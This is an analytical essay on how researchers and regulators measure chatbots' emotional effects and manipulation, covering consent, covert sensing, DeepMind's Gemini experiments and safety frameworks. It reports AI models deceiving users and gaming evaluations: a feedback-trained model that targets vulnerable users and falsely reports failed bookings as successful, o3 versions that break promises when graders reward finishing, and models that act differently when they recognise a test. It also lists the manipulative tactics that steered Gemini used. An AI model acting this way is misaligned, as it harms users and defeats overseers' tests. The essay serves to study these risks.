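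In OpenAI's study of emotional use of ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues write that users should be informed of any experiment relating to emotional wellbeing and should opt in. They therefore recruited separate volunteers for the 28-day trial, obtained IRB approval and paid $100 to those who finished. The principle is good, but it is unclear which experiments it covers. A company could describe a trial of a warmer personality as a test of tone or helpfulness, though it would affect people's feelings just as much. As stated, the principle also covers only experiments, not observation. The same researchers used classifiers to look for loneliness and dependence in more than 3 million ordinary conversations and linked the results to internal user identifiers.

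### Safeguards in the four-week trial

Kirk and colleagues gave people AI companions of varying warmth, knowing that some might become attached. The UK AI Security Institute approved the research through its review process for responsible research, as did an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute. Participants gave informed consent, and during every conversation they could press a "Report Harm" button, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. They received educational material each week, and at the end the researchers explained the study's aims and provided resources on relationships with AI.

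People used the button only to report technical problems, and 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. These results are reassuring about acute distress but less so about dependence, because someone who is growing attached to a chatbot may enjoy using it and see nothing to report.

Stopping was also less simple than pressing a button. Participants got bonuses for completing weeks, which helps keep people in a trial but gives unhappy participants a reason to stay. In one weekly task, part of a set designed to measure the AI's influence, they discussed their willingness to continue with the study. An AI shouldn't be able to influence whether someone leaves, or at least a human should check afterwards that the person really wants to stay.

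### Signals that people don't know they give off

People can skip a question on a questionnaire or lie in their answer, but it is much harder for them to hide a change in their pulse. Many methods avoid the weaknesses of self-report by taking away participants' control over what they disclose, so consent to these methods has to be more specific.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when people don't know a chatbot is using their physiological data. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In one of the first two conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupils, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. People rated it 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 when it had no such data.

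The signals may not explain the whole difference between the two conversations. In the other conversation, the researchers removed the instructions as well as the data, so some of the difference could come from telling a model to adapt its tone. Still, participants couldn't have noticed what was going on, since the headset looked and felt the same in both conversations.

The university's ethics committee approved the deception for the first two conversations only. The topics were everyday opinions, participants could stop at any time, and a debriefing followed. Even the disclosure halfway through was partly false. The experimenter said the chatbot would *now* read participants' signals, but it had already done so, and it received none in one of the two remaining conversations.

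Someone might let a researcher record their heartbeat but object to software inferring that they are anxious, and object more strongly to a chatbot using that inference to change their mind. Researchers should ask for consent to each of these separately, and explain on the consent form what happens if the data reveal something serious, such as an irregular heartbeat or suicidal thoughts. Protecting privacy can make it harder to respond, because if nobody reads the conversations that a classifier labels, no researcher can check on a person whose messages suggest a crisis.

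### The EU's ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines interpret these exceptions narrowly. An employer can't use the medical exception to monitor general stress or look for burnout, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the Act, so a system that detects fatigue in pilots falls outside the ban.

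The ban doesn't cover ordinary text, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which come from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. According to the guidelines, the ban applies to software that infers anger from a face, a voice or typing rhythm, but not to software that infers it from the words of a message. An employer could therefore run classifiers like OpenAI's on what staff write to an office chatbot without breaking this rule, although data protection law would still apply.

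Restricting emotion inference from faces and bodily signals but not from text is odd if the aim is to protect people from having their feelings inferred without their agreement, because text is easier to collect than a pulse and people reveal a great deal in it. The distinction makes more sense as a response to bad science, since faces and bodily signals are unreliable guides to particular emotions. But text classifiers also often misjudge what writers feel.

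AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt from the Act, so a university could probably still use emotion-reading software to study how students react to a chatbot tutor. A school couldn't buy the same software to watch its pupils. The ban also doesn't cover a companion app that someone uses at home, but the Act requires whoever deploys an emotion recognition system there to tell the people exposed to it.

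### Ways to do less harm

Researchers can use milder stimuli, such as losing a £20 draw instead of being threatened with abandonment. This is usually the right place to start, but the results may not extend to stronger stimuli. In the four-week trial, for example, the warmest chatbot wasn't the one people became most attached to.

Stopping rules limit the harm if a study goes badly. A rule for individuals might end someone's participation when their depression score rises by a set amount. Researchers must count each of these exits as an outcome, because otherwise the analysis leaves out the people who fared worst. A rule that stops the whole trial protects people less well against uncommon harms. At the rates in the farewell example, after 200 people per group, about 8 people in one group and 4 in the other would be distressed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

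Donated conversations let researchers study severe harm without causing any. Moore and colleagues had ethical approval for their study of 19 people's chat logs, removed identifying details before the analysis and won't release the logs in full. Consent is still complicated, because relatives provided some logs and one user had died. Studying public posts without asking the people who wrote them is worse. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who retracted a study of Reddit posts after it distressed the community they had written about.

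Companies also change their products without researchers' involvement, and these changes can serve as natural experiments. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, De Freitas and colleagues found that some users mourned their companion as if it had been replaced. The researchers did not cause that grief. But the change affected everyone at once, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of the angry online discussion that followed. Releasing an update to randomly chosen users first would allow a much better comparison, but it would also be an experiment on emotional wellbeing, and by OpenAI's own standard those users should have a choice.

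Tests with simulated users don't put any participants at risk, and Moore and colleagues suggest building these simulations from the patterns in their logs. Such tests can screen out the worst replies before a trial with real people, but they can't replace the trial.

### Whether to exclude vulnerable people

There are clear reasons to exclude people with psychosis, severe depression or recent suicidal thoughts. They face the greatest risk from a bad reply, and some may find it hard to weigh that risk when they consent. A researcher who knowingly gives a delusional person a flattering chatbot is also doing something close to what Moore's logs record. Finally, a study can cause harm that debriefing can't undo.

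However, companion apps don't exclude these people. Keeping them out of a trial protects them for the few weeks it lasts, and then they go back to products that researchers have tested only on others. Medicine has had the same problem with pregnant women, whose exclusion from drug trials left doctors with little evidence about which drugs were safe for them.

Even including vulnerable people isn't enough if researchers report only the average. Suppose that 5% of users lose half a standard deviation of emotional health and nobody else changes:

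0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations

The four-week trial couldn't have ruled out an average loss this small. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a general population and that vulnerable users may suffer explicit harm. Phang and colleagues say they didn't study vulnerable users directly.

It seems right to exclude vulnerable people from experiments that add a suspected harm, but that doesn't rule out including them in experiments that remove one. Researchers could recruit people who already use a companion app heavily and randomly give half the participants a version that doesn't plead with them to stay when they say goodbye. Nobody would get a worse chatbot than the one they had chosen, and comparing the groups would still show the pleading's effect. The researchers would need to have clinicians available, watch for distress at the change itself, as Replika's users showed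 when their app changed, and let people switch back.

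## Testing for manipulation, now and in more capable systems

Successful manipulation can leave people feeling well treated. Suppose a companion chatbot convinces a lonely man that his friends are jealous of him and that he is better off without them. He may truthfully report feeling calmer and better understood, so a questionnaire would show that he is satisfied.

Other weaknesses of self-report are easier to deal with. Someone too embarrassed to admit depending on a chatbot still knows that they do, so a more private questionnaire might help. But the lonely man can answer honestly and still be wrong about how the chatbot treated him, because it has distorted his judgement. Ratings mostly detect manipulation that people notice, as the thumbs-up data from Claude's users suggested.

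Researchers can measure two aspects of manipulation without relying on the person's own judgment. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they can count in transcripts. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking with the model, compared with those of people who didn't.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) measured both in Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by the researchers' employer, Google DeepMind. The study consisted of nine experiments, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three topics (public policy, finance and health), with 10,101 participants in total.

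People first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the steered condition, the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal of moving people towards one side and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the unsteered condition, they gave it a hidden goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive people or invent information. Conversations with Gemini lasted at least five exchanges. The control group didn't talk to an AI and instead read cards with arguments that favoured one side.

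Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and faced two choices, one about a commitment and one about money.

| Topic | Opinion | Commitment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as live facial recognition by police | Signing a petition | Donating some of a bonus ($3 in the US) |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Asking to talk to a financial adviser | Investing an extra $1, which could double, stay the same or halve |
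| Health | Which of two food supplements is better | Asking to talk to a health adviser | Giving up some of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, but participants didn't learn this until the debriefing.

The researchers counted an opinion as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint by any amount. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

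| Outcome | Cards | Unsteered Gemini | Steered Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** opinion strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Opinion flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** opinion strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Opinion flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested the extra money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
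| **Health:** opinion strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Opinion flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for the trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which can look more dramatic. For strengthened opinions in finance, the ratio for steered Gemini is:

(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) ≈ 4.8

Here, 316 of 644 people's opinions (49%) strengthened with steered Gemini, compared with 99 of 588 (17%) with the cards. The rate was about three times as high with steered Gemini, while the odds were almost five times as high.

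A gap between Gemini and the cards doesn't necessarily indicate manipulation either. An honest conversation would probably also persuade more people than a set of cards, especially about investments, where people can ask what the terms mean. Akbulut and colleagues call this outcome "persuasive efficacy" for that reason. The health cards were reviews from other users, and they changed more opinions than the policy or finance cards did, which could partly explain why Gemini did poorly in health.

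People changed their opinions more readily than their actions. Neither the increase in donations nor any of the differences in health choices was significant. The investment result was significant but is hard to interpret because the measure, as the paper defines it, counted everyone who put money into their own final choice of funds, including people who had resisted Gemini's advice.

Results from one country also didn't carry over well to another. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make commitments and give up money, although fewer of them strengthened their opinions. A test that recorded only opinions would have missed their greater willingness to act.

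### More manipulation, similar results

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model look for eight tactics in Gemini's replies about public policy. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming or vilifying another group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, and casting doubt on the user's own perception.

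At least one manipulative tactic appeared in 30.3% of the steered replies and 8.8% of the unsteered ones, but the four policy outcomes barely changed with steering. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't consistently predict how well they work, and that developers need to test both.

Their conclusion seems right, but the evidence doesn't show that manipulative tactics are useless. The opinion comparisons had roughly 500 to 700 people per group, so they could reliably detect only differences of at least about eight or nine percentage points. Steering also made a significant difference on other topics, strengthening more opinions in finance and flipping more in health. The researchers measured the rate of manipulative replies only in policy, so nobody knows how much steering increased it in finance or health.

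The counts are uncertain. The model that did the labelling was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on harder cases. On a small sample of the hard cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha. Ordinary people did worse, at slightly below zero. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large to be a labelling error, but either figure could be far off.

When a language model played the participant, 64.5% of steered replies and 22.3% of unsteered ones were manipulative, at least twice the rates with real people. The researchers attribute the higher rates to differences between how real and simulated participants behave.

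Fear and guilt were two of the most common tactics, and people were less likely to change their beliefs or actions in conversations that contained them. Casting doubt on people and institutions was associated with more belief change, as was vilifying another group. Emotional pressure may have put people off, or Gemini may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the individual tactics, so they can't distinguish these explanations. They also didn't correct these correlations for the number of tests.

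The study didn't measure how frightened or guilty anyone felt. A follow-up could randomly assign people to read a reply containing either a fear appeal or a plain argument for the same policy, then measure their feelings as well as their opinions. Fear appeals might upset people without persuading them, and a test of persuasion alone would not detect that harm.

### How people rated the chatbot that manipulated them

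After the conversations, participants rated Gemini from 1 to 5. In policy conversations, the steered and unsteered versions scored almost the same for helpfulness (4.24 and 4.25) and enjoyment (4.09 and 4.08). Participants did seem to notice a difference, since they rated the steered version slightly less balanced (3.50, compared with 3.70) and slightly less concerned with helping them make the best decision (3.50, compared with 3.64). These drops are small given that the steered version used manipulative tactics more than three times as often.

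In health conversations, people rated the version instructed to manipulate as more helpful than the unsteered version (3.16 versus 2.71), and as more knowledgeable and enjoyable. A developer choosing between the two on user ratings would have picked the manipulative one. Steering may have made Gemini's health conversations livelier, which would help explain both the higher ratings and why the steered version flipped more opinions.

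### Arguing with a chatbot that reads the pulse

Wei and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot as more persuasive when it secretly received data on their heart rate and pupils. Each of the 24 participants had four conversations, two with the data and two without, in which the chatbot argued against an opinion they held. Participants also rated their agreement with the opinion on a seven-point scale before and after.

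Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the data (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). The researchers left out three conversations because the participant started at the neutral midpoint. Opinions shifted an average of 0.57 points more with the data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be close to zero. The 93 conversations came from only 24 people, mostly recruited through a university, and the model was GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old.

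These totals combine conversations from before and after participants learned about the sensing. Everyone learned halfway through, because participants could not unlearn it for a later conversation. The advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points before the disclosure to 0.33 afterwards. Participants may have become more sceptical because they knew about the sensing, or they may have been tired of arguing by the third conversation. Telling a random half of participants at the start would separate these explanations.

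The chatbot received the data along with instructions to adapt to the person's state. In an earlier check of how each affected the replies, four judges compared replies written with and without them. The judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in almost every case when the chatbot had both, in 15% when it had only the instructions, and in 3% when it had only the data. This doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. With the data, it also asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, which might be persuasive regardless of the person's state.

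Mood questionnaires would have missed most of this. The data made no significant difference to positive feelings, valence, arousal or the sense of control, and negative feelings were only slightly higher with it. Even after the disclosure, one participant couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the signals. But the opinion ratings are also self-reports, and some people may have changed theirs by a point out of politeness.

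### A study of 120 people with inconsistent figures

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, October 2026) reports stronger results. In the study, 120 people each completed 12 tasks with replies that were either neutral or used authority, emotional urgency, social proof (the claim that most people agree) or appeals to the common good. Authority had the largest effect, followed by emotional urgency, and some effects lasted a week.

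The outcome measure is a "behavioural vulnerability" index that combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction. The paper doesn't give the weights or report how many people followed the advice, so readers can't tell whether manipulation changed what anyone did. The index also rises as trust falls. If the trust score is the change in people's trust in AI, as the appendix defines it, someone who saw through the manipulation and stopped trusting the chatbot would count as more vulnerable.

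Some of the statistics don't fit together. The correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the index is 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, without an explanation. The paper gives an effect size of 0.41, but its own test result implies less than half of that:

(28.41 × 4) / (28.41 × 4 + 476) ≈ 0.19

The paper also doesn't name the model that produced the replies. Following people for a week and recording whether they comply are good ideas, but these figures aren't reliable enough to rank the tactics or to estimate how long their effects last.

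### From current tests to stronger systems

If a model barely manipulates people in an experiment, its developer must still make several assumptions to conclude that the next, more capable model will be safe to release, each of which could be wrong.

**Researchers must infer large effects from small ones.** Akbulut and colleagues studied mild harm because causing serious harm would be unethical, so the most anyone could lose was a few dollars. People might guard their life savings more carefully than a $3 bonus. But a companion chatbot has months to win someone's trust, while the Gemini conversations could be as short as five exchanges. Kalla's eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on political views, so more time doesn't guarantee more influence, though political views may be harder to change than a lonely person's opinion of a friend. The DeepMind study didn't cover companionship,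 romance or mental health, where emotional manipulation seems most likely to do damage.

Mild effects can still matter without standing in for severe ones, since even small losses add up across millions of users.

To be useful for more capable systems, test results for one model must apply to the next. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated a test from August 2025 that asks models to argue for things like joining an extremist group. By February 2026, the newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Compliance had fallen at two companies and risen at a third within about six months, so it doesn't simply rise or fall as models become more capable.

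Efficacy may follow a steadier trend, but a single study can't show it. Developers could repeat an experiment with each new model and include the previous model as well. Comparing the two within one experiment would remove differences caused by the participants, the topics or the news that month. But experiments with thousands of people are slow, and a developer may release the next model before the results for the last one are ready.

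A stronger model might also use tactics other than the eight that DeepMind counted, which come from a classification of AI manipulation published in 2024. A model that presented only true facts, in the order most likely to mislead a particular person, might score zero for propensity. Efficacy tests could still detect the change in belief, but they couldn't show that manipulation had caused it.

**The model must behave the same way when nobody is testing it.** *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of models that recognised a test and answered accordingly. In one, the model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

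A conversation with a real volunteer probably looks more natural to a model than a scripted test does. But a model could easily recognise the instructions in the DeepMind study as unusual, because they include a hidden goal and a list of tactics. Developers can partly check whether a model behaves differently in tests by running the same classifier on ordinary conversations after release. If manipulation is much more common there than in tests with similar topics and users, the tests are missing some of the manipulation that occurs in ordinary use.

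### When a measure becomes a training target

A measure can also stop working because developers train on it. Suppose a user's rating of a reply, *R*, has two parts:

*R* = *B* + *G*

*B* is how much the reply benefits the user, and *G* is everything else that raises the rating *R*, such as flattery or false hope. If replies differ mostly in *B*, a high rating is good evidence of benefit. But training rewards any increase in *R*, and flattering people is often easier than solving their problems. As more of the increase comes from *G*, a high rating becomes weaker evidence of benefit.

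*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small Llama model and simulated users, who rated each conversation as positive or negative. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst, then repeated the process with the new version.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with ordinary safety training. The model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted that support and rewarded it. It also learned to claim that failed flight bookings had gone through, because users gave poor ratings when it mentioned the error.

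In a further experiment with therapy-like conversations, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background information contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to use those hints, encouraging these users and giving everyone else sensible advice. Someone who checked 50 random conversations would have a good chance of finding no vulnerable users at all:

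0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before the training. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation that the other model didn't catch.

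The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. The study therefore can't show how often such manipulation happens in practice, but it does show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, whose training also used thumbs-up data, suggests that a milder form can occur in a real product.

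Replacing ratings with sensors wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit the measure. A model trained to keep people's brows relaxed might learn to avoid giving bad news, and one trained to lower their heart rates might learn to give dull responses. Developers can protect a measure by using it only for testing and never for training. They also need to avoid picking the model version that scores best on it, because repeated selection has a similar effect to training.

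Even a measure that developers keep out of training may be unreliable if the model has learned a more general habit of doing what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues tested for that habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. They trained two copies of the same version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

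| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. These versions came from a capabilities training run without safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. The tasks also involved code, not emotional conversations. But if a companion chatbot had the same habit and had learned in training that graders penalise guilt appeals, it could pass every test for guilt appeals and still use them where it expected no grader.

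### Safety frameworks and EU law

AI developers publish frameworks describing the dangers they test for before releasing a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to the threshold, and sets alert levels below it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must make a documented case that its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model publicly.

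The methods behind the company's manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro come from experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The framework doesn't specify how large a change in belief would count as substantial, and it treats manipulation as something people might misuse a model to do. A companion app that makes users dependent through ordinary training for engagement doesn't fit that description well.

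OpenAI has moved away from this kind of testing. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its main safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics highlighted the change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, does cover manipulation, but mainly in the form of influence operations and election interference. It sets risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, and it argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

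Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, because the evidence is often a network of accounts that no laboratory test would reveal. It is less suited to a chatbot that manipulates the person it is talking to, who may not complain. In such cases monitoring could measure propensity but not efficacy, because without a comparison group a company can't tell how the person would have felt or acted otherwise.

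Anthropic's safety policy did not address manipulation when AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compared the companies' frameworks.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which can be psychological. The ban applies to any AI system, including a companion app, but it doesn't prescribe a test. Proving a breach would require evidence about both the technique and its consequences.

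Article 55 requires the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that need particular attention, and that signatories have to develop scenarios of how each could cause real-world harm. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also expects signatories to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk.

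| Framework or law | What it covers | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Large changes in belief and behaviour that could lead to severe harm | Tests before release, with alert levels |
| OpenAI | Influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns | Mainly monitoring after release |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | None specified |
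| EU code of practice | Manipulation as one of four major risks of advanced models | Risk scenarios and state-of-the-art model evaluations |

OpenAI says its document summarizes how it follows the code, but its preference for monitoring fits poorly with the code's requirement for model evaluations. The company could reply that the science is too new for a standard test, and DeepMind calls its own approach exploratory. But DeepMind's experiments show that a company can measure both propensity and efficacy with real people, so it would be hard to argue that state-of-the-art testing includes neither.

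These frameworks and laws focus on what people believe and do. None requires a company to measure how its chatbot makes people feel, so a model that regularly frightened users without changing their minds could pass a persuasion test.
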